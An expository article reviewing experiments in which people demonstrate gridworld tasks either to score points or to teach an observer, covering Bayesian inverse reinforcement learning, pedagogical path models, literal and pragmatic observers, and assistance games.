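# Showing versus doing: experiments on how people demonstrate tasks when they teach

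## What a showing-versus-doing experiment tests

Showing-versus-doing experiments compare how people carry out a task for its own sake with how they carry it out when someone will learn by watching them. Participants move a marker one step at a time across a small board of squares, called a *gridworld*, and win or lose points depending on the squares they enter. The *demonstrator* is the person or simulated player whose moves are recorded. The *observer* is the person or algorithm that watches those moves and infers something about the task. Demonstrators in the *Do condition* only have to complete the task for points, while those in the *Show condition* also know that an observer will learn from their moves. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, introduced the design in 2016. The design is relevant to the psychology of teaching and to machine learning, where some programs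 infer what people want by watching what they do.

In one of the grids, a yellow square ends the round and is worth ten points, and white squares are worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan are each either safe (zero points) or dangerous (minus two). Nothing about a colour shows whether it is safe, and the values change from round to round. The demonstrator knows the values, unlike the observer.

Suppose two people play a round in which orange and cyan squares are safe and purple squares are dangerous. One takes the shortest safe route to the yellow square, which crosses a few cyan squares. The other walks along the orange squares, crosses to cyan, steps back and forth over the border, and then heads for the yellow square. Both finish with ten points. Someone watching the short route could conclude that cyan is probably safe but would learn little about orange, since the player may have skipped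 the orange squares because they were out of the way. The longer route is good evidence that both colours are safe. It also hints that purple is dangerous, since a player who made a detour to visit two colours but never stepped on the third probably had a reason. Whether the watcher draws that conclusion depends on whether they think the player was trying to be informative.

### Planning a path

To predict which path a player will take, researchers describe the grid as a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model of problems in which each choice affects the situation in which the next is made. A *state* is a situation the player can be in, here the position of the marker. An *action* is a step up, down, left or right. A transition rule determines which state follows from each state and action, and "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.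 The *reward function* gives the number of points each kind of square is worth. Because each of the three colours can be safe or dangerous, there are eight possible reward functions. They are *feature-based*, meaning that they depend on a property of the square, its colour, so someone who has learned one can use it on a new grid where the colours are in different places.

The last ingredient is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for every step of delay. The coloured grid has no penalty for a long walk, so without discounting the short route and the wandering one would be equally good. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) set the factor at 0.99 when they simulated players who were only doing the task. At that rate, ten points collected on the sixth step are worth about 9.5 at the start, and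 ten points collected on the sixteenth step about 8.6, a modest difference that makes the short route the best one.

From these ingredients one can compute the *action value*, written Q\*(s, a): the total discounted reward that a player can expect from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. A perfect player would always take the action with the highest value. Real players slip, so the models use *softmax choice*, in which better actions are more probable but never certain:

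$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\lambda}}$$

Here R is the reward function, the sum runs over all the actions open to the player, and λ is a temperature. When λ is close to zero the player almost always picks the best action; when it is very large the player moves nearly at random. (The 2016 paper labels λ an "inverse temperature", but in the formula it works as a temperature.)

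Suppose a player has two possible moves, one worth 10 points and the other worth 8 because it crosses a dangerous square. With λ = 1, the odds that the player chooses the better move are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. The probability rises to 98 per cent with λ = 0.5 and falls to 73 per cent with λ = 2. If the two moves were worth the same, each would have a probability of 50 per cent for any λ. A player who chooses moves this way, only for the points they bring, is doing *instrumental planning*.

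### Inferring the reward function from the path

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who knows it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and produces behaviour. In an early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions will usually fit the same behaviour. For example, the short route across the coloured grid is the best route whether or not some colour that it never touches is safe.

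Ramachandran and Amir responded in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) by assigning a probability to every candidate reward function instead of choosing one, and treating each of the expert's actions as evidence. The observer starts with a prior probability for each candidate. After each action in the path, the observer applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying each candidate's current probability by the probability that an expert with that reward function would have taken that action, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

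Suppose the observer starts with even odds on whether orange is safe, and the player can reach the goal by two equally long routes, one over an orange square and one over a white square. If orange is safe, the routes are worth the same and the player steps on orange half the time. If orange is dangerous, the softmax figures above imply that the player steps on it only 12 per cent of the time (with λ = 1, and leaving discounting aside). Seeing the player step on orange therefore raises the probability that orange is safe from 50 to 81 per cent, and a second such step, at another square with the same choice, raises it to 95 per cent. Seeing the player choose white is much weaker evidence, raising the probability that orange is dangerous only to 64 per cent, because the player would choose white half the time even if orange were safe.

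So a player who wants to be understood has a reason to step on safe colours that a player who only wants points does not have. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, make the same point with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. A person who knows the grass is allowed will use grass and pavement equally often if they only want to get across, but will always take the grass if they want the robot to learn.

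The usual methods do not account for this second kind of person. Ramachandran and Amir assume that their expert is trying to maximise accumulated reward and that the expert's way of choosing does not change with what has happened earlier. A teacher can violate both assumptions. Stepping back and forth between orange and cyan does not improve the score, and its purpose depends on what the observer has already seen. Milli and Dragan consider near-optimal behaviour a sensible assumption in many settings, such as when a self-driving car learns from ordinary motorists, but a doubtful one when people know that the machine is there to learn.

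A *literal observer* assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, while a *pragmatic observer* assumes that the demonstrator is trying to inform. Teaching does not necessarily confuse a literal observer. The calculation with the orange square used the literal assumption throughout, and the informative step still moved the estimate further in the right direction than the uninformative one. Experiments are needed to find out how far real teaching helps or misleads such an observer.

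### Where the question came from

Psychologists already had a theory of how to teach helpfully with examples, where no path is involved. Most models of learning treat the examples a learner meets as more or less random draws. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) instead models a teacher who favours the examples that most raise the learner's belief in the right answer, and a learner who knows this. Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with even numbers. Someone drawing at random, with replacement, from a finite list of even numbers would be equally likely to produce {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. But {2, 2, 2} is a poor lesson, because a beginner would probably conclude that "even numbers" means the number 2.

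In an example from Shafto and colleagues, a learner has to identify a segment of a line from two points, each labelled as inside or outside the segment. Three pairs of points fit the true answer. Two of them also fit one wrong answer each, which leaves the learner 50 per cent confident in the true answer, while the third fits only the true answer. Random selection would produce the third pair a third of the time. A teacher who picks pairs in proportion to how strongly they make the learner believe the true answer will choose it half the time, before teacher and learner start to reason about each other's reasoning.

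When 18 students at the University of Louisville marked two points on a board to convey a rectangle, their points inside it clustered in the corners (87 per cent, after a correction for area), and their points outside it lay close to the edges. Learners can infer more from the points if they know a teacher chose them. According to the authors, a learner needs six particular points to be certain of a rectangle if the points come at random, but two points from a helpful teacher can support a strong inference.

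A path across a grid, unlike a pair of points, has consequences of its own. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes a father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes. He wants the shoes tied and also wants her to learn how to do it, and these aims can conflict because the clearest demonstration is slow and exaggerated. The paper uses the term *belief-directed planning* for choosing actions based on both their ordinary results and their effect on what an observer believes. Demonstrators on the coloured grid face a similar problem. Those in the Show condition still win and lose points according to the squares they enter, so they lose points if they cross a dangerous square to teach something.

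The other source of the question is research on machines that serve people's goals. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that efficiently making a cup of coffee while a robot watches is a bad way to teach it to make coffee. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are. They proposed a formal game, an example of an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. The human has enough incentive to teach without being told to, because a robot that understands the goal will earn more reward for both of them.

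Their worked example shows how strong the incentive can be. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples, and only the person knows what each is worth. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 points and a staple 0.51. A person who considered only their own output would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumed the person was simply maximising the value of their own output would infer that they preferred staples, but not how strongly, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02 points, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

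Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that in some games the best response to a literal robot is to depart from expert behaviour. They also ran simulations on a grid with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A demonstrator that simply maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. Demonstrations computed to be instructive gave the robot a better estimate of the reward on every measure. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later solved larger versions of the game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and those solutions also included teaching.

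However, the "human" in all these results is a computed policy. The theory shows that people have a reason to teach, but it cannot show that they act on it or that they teach as an optimal player would. A real person might not notice that a detour would help the observer, or might take detours that only confuse the observer.

### The three questions

The experiments address that gap, most basically by testing how paths change when people teach. Ho and colleagues have tested this on three kinds of grid, where people convey the location of a goal, which colours are safe, or how a special square that can make the marker jump works. A difference between the Do and Show conditions would show little by itself, because people distracted or puzzled by the instructions also wander, which amounts to a higher temperature in the softmax model. The detours therefore have to carry information about the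 task.

The next question is whether observers, human or algorithmic, learn more from Show paths than from Do paths. In practice, an observer may not know whether the demonstrator was teaching, and one who wrongly assumes so can draw conclusions that are too strong.

The remaining questions are how large the two effects are and how consistently they appear across people and tasks. Counting papers would be misleading, because several use the same recordings. Ho and colleagues collected paths for their coloured grid in 2016, then used them as the demonstrations in their 2018 study of human observers. Milli and Dragan tested their robots on the same paths.

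## Designing a grid task in which teaching and doing call for different paths

A grid experiment can detect teaching only if the most informative path differs from the path a player would take anyway. If the goal lies at the end of a corridor, a teacher and a player who only wants points will take the same path. Ho and colleagues designed three tasks in which these paths can differ. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay.

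### Three possible goals

In the simplest task, three squares, labelled %, & and #, could each hold the reward. From the starting square, & is up and to the right, # is down and to the right, and % is down and to the left. A player heading for & can go up first or right first, and both routes are equally long. Going right is ambiguous, since a player heading for # might do the same, but going up makes sense only for &. Similarly, going left first makes sense only for %. No first move shows that the goal is #, because right also leads towards & and down also leads towards %. The model of teaching that Ho and colleagues tested therefore predicts a difference between the Do and Show conditions for & and %, but none for #.

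Sixty people took part, and Ho and colleagues analysed 59 because one person's data were missing. Everyone first completed a learning block in which they had to find the reward without hints. In the test rounds, Do participants read "The reward is at location X", with one of the symbols in place of X, and earned a bonus that depended on how many correct goals they reached. Show participants read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X". They expected a bonus that depended on how well a randomly matched partner, who did not know the location, would do after seeing their moves. There were nine test rounds, three for each goal, in the same order for everyone: %, &, #, &, %, #, %, #, &. Because the order was fixed, practice or boredom would affect both conditions alike, but it could distort comparisons between goals.

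An obvious weakness of the task is that anyone who watches the whole path sees where it ends. The conference that accepted the 2016 paper published six anonymous reviews of the version Ho and colleagues submitted. One reviewer asked whether the clearer routes were of any use to a learner, and whether there were any learners at all. Another thought the experiment might not be worth including, because the coloured grid made the same point with a more interesting task. The three-goal grid does test whether people make their destination clear early. That would help a partner who had to react before the path was finished, but the partner in this task did not have to.

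### Three colours that are safe or dangerous

With a coloured grid, the observer has something to learn beyond where the path ends. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues explain why the rewards had to depend on a feature such as colour. If the observer will face exactly the same grid, the best way to teach is to do the task well and let the observer copy the moves. Copying fails on a new grid, where the observer may also need to know about colours that the demonstrator's shortest route does not cross.

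A recording error lost the data of two of the sixty participants, leaving 29 in each condition. Participants received $1.00 plus two cents for each point they scored, and each step onto a dangerous square cost them four cents. The ten points for reaching the yellow square consisted of five for the square itself and five for completing the round. Several reviewers noticed that the submitted version of the paper gave the total as five in one place and ten in another.

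The training consisted of eight pairs of rounds, one pair for each of the eight possible reward functions. In the first round of each pair, participants had to find out which colours were safe by stepping on them, with immediate feedback on the points they won or lost. In the second, they used what they had learned on a new grid, without feedback. Each participant completed the pairs in a random order.

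The researchers split the participants into the two conditions only after this training, so both groups had the same practice. In the test phase, everyone played eight more rounds, again one for each reward function. They now knew at the start of each round which colours were safe. They no longer received feedback on each step, but they could easily work out the points. A participant who avoided every dangerous square would collect 80 points in this phase, worth $1.60.

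Participants in the Do condition simply read which colours were safe. Those in the Show condition read "Show your partner that the safe colors are", followed by the colours. The researchers also told the Show participants that another person would see their behaviour but not the points, that this partner would apply what they learned to a new grid, and that the points the partner won there would count towards the demonstrator's bonus.

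The partner cannot see the points. If the points were visible, a demonstrator could teach that purple is dangerous by stepping on it once and letting the partner watch the score drop. With the points hidden, a step onto purple suggests that purple is safe. The partner has to learn from the demonstrator's choices, which is the problem inverse reinforcement learning tries to solve.

Ho and colleagues describe the learning block in the three-goal task, which trained participants on the coloured grid, as a way to familiarise them with the domain. It also put every future demonstrator in a position much like the observer's, since they had just spent eight rounds applying knowledge of the colours to an unfamiliar grid. That experience cannot explain a difference between the conditions on its own, because Do participants had it too. But it may have made the Show participants better teachers than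 people who had not learned the task recently, such as an expert who learned it years ago.

### Squares that make the marker jump

In the third task, the observer has to learn how the world works rather than what is worth points. Each round starts at the bottom centre of a grid, and the player has to reach a yellow square worth 50 points in as few steps as possible. The player loses one point for each step and ten for each red square they land on. Green squares are "jumpers". A player who moves off one sometimes travels two squares instead of one, passing over the square in between. This happens three-quarters of the time with strong jumpers and a quarter of the time with weak ones. All the jumpers in a round are the same type, and the observer has to work out which.

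Ho and colleagues recruited 80 people. After learning the controls, participants explored 16 grids without knowing whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and no grid let them try a jumper without some risk of landing on red. After each grid, they had to identify the jumper type, and they won 50 points if they were right or lost 50 if they were wrong. The researchers then assigned 39 people to the Do condition and 41 to the Show condition. Both groups knew the jumper type in every test round. Show participants also expected a partner to watch them and identify the type, and they would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

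Everyone played each of the eight test grids twice, once with strong jumpers and once with weak ones. The researchers arranged some parts of the grids to favour a route that uses strong jumpers, some to favour a route suited to weak jumpers, and some to be useful with either.

Suppose the marker is on a green square, with a red square ahead of it and a safe square just beyond. If the jumper is strong, the player has a three-quarters chance of clearing the red square in one step, which loses one point. Otherwise the marker lands on red, and the player loses ten points for the square and two for the steps onto and off it. The average loss in reaching the safe square is 3.75 points. With a weak jumper, the same calculation gives 9.25 points. If the safe way round takes six steps, a player who only wants points should jump when the jumpers are strong and walk when they are weak.

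An observer can learn from such a jump in two ways. They can look at how far the marker moved, which requires no thought about the player's intentions. Starting from even odds, one jump over two squares raises the probability that the jumpers are strong to 75 per cent, and a second raises it to 90 per cent. They can also consider why the player took the risk, which would be a poor choice with weak jumpers. The attempt is therefore informative even when it fails and the marker lands on red. Ho and colleagues designed the task with this in mind, because a demonstrator has a reason to take unnecessary risks only if they expect the observer to think about why they took them.

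### What a detour costs

On the coloured grid, a longer path earns exactly as much as a shorter one if it stays on safe squares. A reviewer pointed this out because Ho and colleagues had described the longer paths as potentially suboptimal. The reviewer also saw no sign that participants had any reason to think shorter paths were better. The published paper describes no penalty for steps in either experiment. Ho and colleagues assume that the drawback of a longer path is negligible when they explain why a teacher might go back and forth in the three-goal task.

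The objection is correct. Demonstrators on the coloured grid hardly ever have to make a sacrifice like the one in the paperclip example. A demonstrator could lose two points by crossing a dangerous square to reach a safe colour on the far side, but the crossing would suggest that the dangerous colour was safe. In most cases the most informative path also earns all ten points, and Ho and colleagues found no difference in total points between the conditions. The experiment can show that people choose an informative path among equally rewarding ones, but not how many points they would give up to be informative.

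The comparison can still be useful even though extra steps carried no penalty. Do participants had no financial reason to take the shortest path either, yet they generally took efficient routes. Extra steps took time and effort, and people who do online jobs for a fixed fee plus a bonus have a reason to finish quickly. Show participants evidently thought the extra steps were worthwhile. The lack of a penalty may have affected how many they took, however, since the rules did not discourage stepping back and forth many times, and some participants made paths of more than 25 steps.

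The same reviewer suggested modelling the task with a small penalty for every action instead of with discounting. The jumper task has such a penalty in the game itself, so demonstrators lose points by taking a detour. The penalty was only one point per step, while a right answer from the partner earned the demonstrator 100 points more than a wrong one. An extra step therefore broke even on average if it raised the chance of a right answer by one percentage point.

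An observer who judges the jumpers only by how far the marker moves will be right 75 per cent of the time after one jump and 84 per cent of the time after three, going with the majority. The improvement is worth about 9.4 points to the demonstrator, so two extra jumps over safe squares are worthwhile even if they take nine extra steps. An unnecessary risk can also be worth taking. If using a strong jumper to cross a red square loses 3.75 points on average, and a safe route makes the same progress in two steps, the jump loses 1.75 points more than the safe route. The demonstrator still gains overall if the jump makes the partner 2 percentage points more likely to answer correctly.

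People who teach under these terms show that they will give up points to do so, which the coloured grid could not establish. But a player who cared only about their own total would give them up too. To find out how people weigh points against information, researchers could deduct a different number of points per step in each group, for example zero, one or five, while keeping the partner's answer worth the same amount. If demonstrators are balancing the two, their detours should get shorter as the deduction rises.

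### Separate groups and an absent partner

Each person took part in only one condition of one task. Testing the same people in both conditions would have let the researchers compare each person with themselves, which removes much of the variation between careful and careless players. But a person who had just spent several rounds showing which colours were safe might keep wandering over them when asked only to score points, and one who had done both would probably guess what the researchers were comparing. Separate groups avoid these problems but make differences harder to detect. With 29 people in each group, a standard two-sided test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology. With groups of 41 and 39, the test has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63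 of a standard deviation. Collecting eight or sixteen rounds from each person makes that person's average more reliable but does not increase the number of people in the sample.

The partner was not present in any of the tasks, so participants never saw anyone react to their demonstrations and could not adjust them in response. On the coloured grid, Ho and colleagues paid every Show participant as though the partner had done as well as possible, so having an imaginary or incompetent pupil did not reduce anyone's pay. Real observers saw the paths later, in separate experiments that began with Ho and colleagues in 2018.

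This arrangement is practical because nobody has to wait for a partner to log in, and each demonstrator responds to the same instructions rather than to a particular learner's behaviour. It also suits the usual setting in machine learning, where a program often receives recordings that people made beforehand. But it leaves out much of ordinary teaching, because the demonstrators had to guess in advance what would be unclear. A parent showing a child how to tie a shoelace can see when the child is lost and repeat that step.

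Some participants may also have doubted that the partner existed, since people who do many online studies have reason to be suspicious of unseen partners. Participants who doubted it would have little incentive to teach. Their Show paths would then be more like the Do paths, and the measured effect of teaching would be too small.

### What the Show instruction combines

The design's main limitation is that the Show condition differs from the Do condition in several ways at once. Show participants believe that somebody will watch them, know that this person needs to learn something, see an on-screen instruction to show it, and are paid partly according to the result. Milli and Dragan describe the payment on the coloured grid as the demonstrator's own points plus whatever the learner earns. If the partner's grid was also worth ten points a round, a Show participant could earn up to $3.20 in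 the test phase, while a Do participant could earn $1.60.

The payment also differs between tasks. In the three-goal task, the partner's performance replaced the demonstrator's own score as the basis for the bonus. On the coloured grid, the partner's performance added to that score. In the jumper task, it could add to the score or reduce it, since the demonstrator lost 50 points for a wrong answer. Differences in results between tasks could therefore come from the incentives as well as the grids.

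Any of these ingredients might change a path on its own. People who know that someone is watching may take more care or show off. People with more money at stake may concentrate harder, although on the coloured grid that would more likely make their paths efficient than make them wander. Someone who reads "Show your partner that the safe colors are orange and cyan" might walk over orange and cyan because the sentence names them, without thinking about what a partner would conclude. Participants in the Do group also saw the names of the colours, but nobody asked them to do anything with the names.

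Four additional groups on the coloured grid would help to separate these explanations. The table sets them beside the two original conditions.

| Group | Does someone watch? | Does the watcher need to learn the colours? | Does the screen ask the player to show them? | What counts towards the bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do | No | – | No | Own points |
| Higher pay | No | – | No | Own points, at four cents each |
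| Informed watcher | Yes | No | No | Own points |
| Request only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own points |
| Incentive only | Yes | Yes | No | Own and partner's points |
| Show | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own and partner's points |

The group with higher pay would test whether money alone changes the paths. In the group with an informed watcher, participants would know that the watcher had already seen the list of safe colours. They would have nothing left to teach, so any detours would have to come from having an audience. The request-only group would show whether people teach when they have nothing to gain from it, as many people presumably do when a stranger asks for help.

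The incentive-only group would be the most relevant to the theory of assistance games, in which nobody asks the human to teach. Participants would see the same plain statement of which colours are safe as the Do group, and would have to work out for themselves that teaching benefits them. If they took the same detours as the Show group, that would be good evidence that an incentive is enough to make people teach. If they walked straight to the goal, designers of systems based on assistance games would have to ask people explicitly to teach.

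How much the missing groups matter depends on the question. Someone training a household robot usually knows that it is recording, wants it to learn, and will benefit if it does. A condition that combines all three is reasonably realistic for predicting what that person will do, and the difference between Do and Show estimates their joint effect. That difference is less informative about someone who knows that a machine is watching but has not thought about what it might learn, such as a driver whose car records every journey.

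Separating the ingredients would require a larger study than any of the originals, because the differences between neighbouring groups in the table would probably be smaller than the difference between Do and Show. To have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the study would need about 64 people per group, or 384 for all six.

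## Predicting the path a teacher should take

Wandering paths are good evidence of teaching only if a theory predicts where a teacher should wander. Such a theory needs several levels of reasoning, because a teacher has to work out what an observer will conclude, and the observer may in turn think about what the teacher intended. Milli and Dragan's grass-and-pavement example includes all of these levels and is small enough to work out by hand.

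### Crossing the grass

The robot watches a person cross a park by one of two equally quick routes, one over grass and one over pavement. It knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed, and it starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed too.

A doer is someone who only wants to get across. If grass is allowed, a doer uses each surface with probability 1/2. If grass is forbidden, a doer always uses the pavement, barring mistakes.

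A literal observer who sees the person on the grass can be certain that grass is allowed. If it sees the person on the pavement, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 1} = \frac13$$

Now suppose the person is a teacher who wants the robot to learn the rule, and picks each route with probability proportional to how strongly a literal observer would then believe the truth. If grass is allowed, the observer would believe the truth with probability 1 after seeing the teacher walk on the grass, and 1/3 after seeing the teacher walk on the pavement. Dividing each number by their sum gives a 3/4 probability that the teacher takes the grass and a 1/4 probability that the teacher takes the pavement. If grass is forbidden, the teacher always takes the pavement, because walking on the grass would convince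 the observer that grass is allowed.

A pragmatic observer expects this kind of teacher. It also becomes certain if it sees the person on the grass, but it draws a stronger conclusion from pavement:

$$P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times 1} = \frac15$$

Both observers saw the same walk, but the pragmatic one inferred more because it accounted for what a helpful person would have done if walking on the grass had been allowed. Ho and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. If a friend says "I ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator", you assume some is left, because a friend who had finished it and wanted you to know would have said so.

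The stronger conclusion is correct only if the person is teaching. If the person is a doer, the probability that grass is allowed is 1/3, and the pragmatic observer is too confident. *Communication in Action* therefore also describes an observer who is unsure whether the demonstrator is trying to inform, and who infers this together with the facts about the task. In the lawn example, an observer who initially thinks doing and teaching are equally likely would see the person take the pavement and put the probability that grass is allowed at 3/11, or about 27 per cent. Seeing the person on the grass would instead make the observer certain that grass is allowed, and would raise the estimated probability that the person was teaching from 50 to 60 per cent.

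The reasoning could continue. A teacher who expected a pragmatic observer would use allowed grass 5/6 of the time. An observer who expected that teacher, and saw the teacher take the pavement, would put the probability that grass is allowed at 1/7. The next observer would put it at 1/9, and it would keep falling towards zero with each further layer. Ho and colleagues mostly stop at the pragmatic observer, citing research on strategic games in which a few layers of reasoning were enough to predict what people do.

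### A limit on what a literal observer can learn

One walk on the pavement can make a literal observer at most 2/3 sure that grass is forbidden, however sensibly the person behaves, because even a perfect doer would choose the pavement half the time if both surfaces were allowed. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove a general version of this limit. Suppose *m* actions are equally good for one goal, and only *k* of them are equally good for another. A literal observer who starts with even odds and sees one of the *k* shared actions can assign a probability of at most *m*/(*m* + *k*) to the goal with fewer good actions. In the lawn example, *m* = 2 and *k* = 1, which gives the limit of 2/3.

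The limit is more serious when the observer starts with the wrong idea. If the robot initially puts the chance that grass is forbidden below one-third, it will still think grass is probably allowed after seeing the person use the pavement. In Lazarski and Fisac's example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. The robot can start so confident in the wrong shape that it completes that shape whichever block the person adds next. A pragmatic robot can avoid this mistake because it considers which block the person would have added to signal the other shape.

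This limit applies to a single choice. A literal observer who saw the person choose pavement at two separate crossings would also reach 1/5, so for the lawn, the pragmatic observer's extra reasoning has the same effect as one more observation.

### Choosing a whole path

The teacher on the lawn follows the rule that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2016, with its one adjustable number set to 1. The rule gives the probability that a teacher who knows the reward function R will choose the path j:

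$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{literal}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{literal}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

The numerator is a literal observer's belief in the true reward function after seeing the whole path, raised to the power α. The sum runs over all the paths the teacher might take. With α = 1, the teacher picks paths in proportion to that belief. With α = 2, the grass and the pavement in the lawn example have weights of 1 and 1/9, so the teacher uses the grass 90 per cent of the time when it is allowed. With a very large α, the teacher always uses the grass when it is allowed, as in Milli and Dragan's illustration. A pragmatic observer who expected this would be certain that grass was forbidden as soon as it saw the person on the pavement. As α approaches zero, the teacher chooses at random.

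Ho and colleagues derived three predictions from this rule. One is that a teacher will take the less ambiguous of two equally long routes to a goal. A reviewer could not see how this followed and asked for a mathematical derivation. The paper's supplement gives a proof for a grid of six squares. If the player starts in the middle of the bottom row and the possible goals, X and Y, are in the top left and top right corners, the player can reach X by going left and then up, or up and then left. A doer heading for Y might well go up first and could then enter X by mistake. The same doer would have to make two mistakes to reach X by going left first. Going left first is therefore better evidence that the player's goal is X.

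The proof establishes the direction of the preference but not its size, which can be tiny. Suppose a doer picks an unhelpful move one time in ten and otherwise chooses evenly among the helpful ones. A literal observer would be 98 per cent sure of X after seeing the clearer route and 95 per cent sure after seeing the other. With α = 1, a teacher choosing between these two routes would take the clearer one only 51 per cent of the time, and even with α = 20 only 64 per cent. For the three-goal grid, Ho and colleagues showed the two most probable model paths to each goal but not their probabilities, which the same reviewer had requested. The probabilities would show whether the model favours those paths strongly or only slightly.

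The rule also predicts that a teacher on the coloured grid will visit every safe colour. In the earlier round, only purple is dangerous. A step onto a coloured square is "telling" if the player could just as easily have used a white one. With the softmax figures from earlier (λ = 1), one telling step makes a literal observer 81 per cent sure that a colour is safe. A path with a telling step on cyan alone makes the observer about 20 per cent sure of the full reward function (0.81 × 0.5 × 0.5). Adding a telling step on orange raises this to 33 per cent. If the player also passes up a purple square for an equally convenient white one, it reaches 42 per cent. For the same reason, a teacher should stay on safe coloured squares even when white ones are available.

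The remaining prediction is that teachers will loop. Suppose the player steps from an orange square back to the square they came from, then steps onto orange again. A literal observer treats the backward step as a slip. If a doer is about equally likely to make that slip whichever colours are safe, the slip barely changes the observer's beliefs. But the second step onto orange counts as new evidence. Looping works whenever a player can repeat an informative move by making uninformative moves in between.

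This rule takes no direct account of points, which is a serious gap. The teacher would find a path that lost a hundred points as attractive as one that lost none if both left the observer with the same belief. The rule also does not discourage long paths. In the version they submitted, Ho and colleagues added a preference for short paths to match the data from the coloured grid. One reviewer found this addition unsatisfactory.

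The rule is also hard to use in practice, because a program has to list all the paths, and with four possible moves on each square there are about a million billion sequences of 25 moves. Ho and colleagues therefore set a maximum length and discarded any path that was too improbable for every kind of doer. For the three-goal grid, the limits were four steps and a probability of one in a million. Some people made much longer paths on the coloured grid, and the model could handle those only by turning its probabilities for short paths into probabilities for single moves.

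### Planning one move at a time

In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho and colleagues replaced the single choice of a path with a series of choices between moves. The player's situation now has two parts: the position of the marker and what a literal observer believes so far. Each move can change both. The player earns the usual points, plus a bonus for any rise in the observer's belief in the truth, and pays a penalty for any fall. *Communication in Action* uses the same approach, and its supplement gives the value of a move as

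$$Q(s,b,a;w) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a;w)\Big[r(s,a,s';w) + \beta\big(b'(w)-b(w)\big) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',b',a';w)\Big]$$

Here w is the truth the player wants to convey, such as which colours are safe. The player is at s, the observer's current beliefs are b, and the player is considering action a. The marker may land on various squares s′, each with its own probability. For each square, the player adds the points r, the weight β times the change in the observer's belief in w, and the value of continuing as well as possible from there, multiplied by the discount factor γ. The observer's new belief b′ comes from the literal observer's usual update, which now also accounts for how likely the move was to have that result.

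If β is zero, the bonus disappears and the player is a doer. The larger β is, the more points the player will give up to be understood. On the lawn, walking on the grass when it is allowed raises the robot's belief in the truth from 1/2 to 1, while taking the pavement lowers it to 1/3. The difference is 2/3, so with β = 10 a teacher would accept a loss of up to about 6.7 points to walk on the grass if, for example, it was muddy. If the robot also knew about the mud, it would expect even a doer to avoid the grass, so it would learn almost nothing from seeing the player take the pavement. The difference would shrink to about 1/2, and the teacher would accept a loss of up to about five points.

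Ho and colleagues used β = 10 when they simulated teachers on the coloured grid. A teacher loses two points by stepping on a dangerous square, so with this β, and ignoring discounting, the step is worthwhile only if it raises the observer's belief in the true reward function by at least 0.2. This will seldom happen, because the squares beyond would have to be informative enough to make up for both the lost points and the false impression that the colour was safe.

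If we again ignore discounting, the bonuses along a path add up to the observer's final belief minus its starting belief, so a teacher gains nothing by continuing to demonstrate something the observer already believes. An observer on the coloured grid starts with a belief of 1/8 in each of the eight reward functions. With β = 10, a teacher can therefore earn at most 8.75 points from teaching, however long the path, compared with ten for reaching the goal.

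Discounting limits looping because each extra step reduces the value of reaching the goal. The simulations used a discount factor of 0.95, so a two-step loop takes at most about one point off the ten at the goal. At β = 10, the loop is worthwhile if it raises the observer's belief by at least about 10 percentage points. Suppose the observer has already worked out the other colours and has seen one telling step on orange. A second such step would raise the observer's belief from 81 to 95 per cent, but a third would raise it only to 99 per cent, so the teacher should loop once and then head for the goal.

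The number of loops also depends on how careless the observer expects a doer to be. In the 2018 simulations, the doer that the observer imagined had a temperature of 3, while the simulated doer had one of 0.08. Ho and colleagues chose these numbers so that the paths would look broadly like human ones. An observer who expects so many mistakes is only 60 per cent sure that orange is safe after one telling step, and needs five to reach 87 per cent, so a teacher has good reason to repeat the demonstration. The simulations in *Communication in Action* assume a far more careful doer, with a temperature of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of choosing a move at random. If four moves are available, a single telling step makes the observer about 97.5 per cent sure, and going back to repeat it is not worth the delay. Teachers should therefore make more loops when they expect the observer to put a single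 step down to carelessness.

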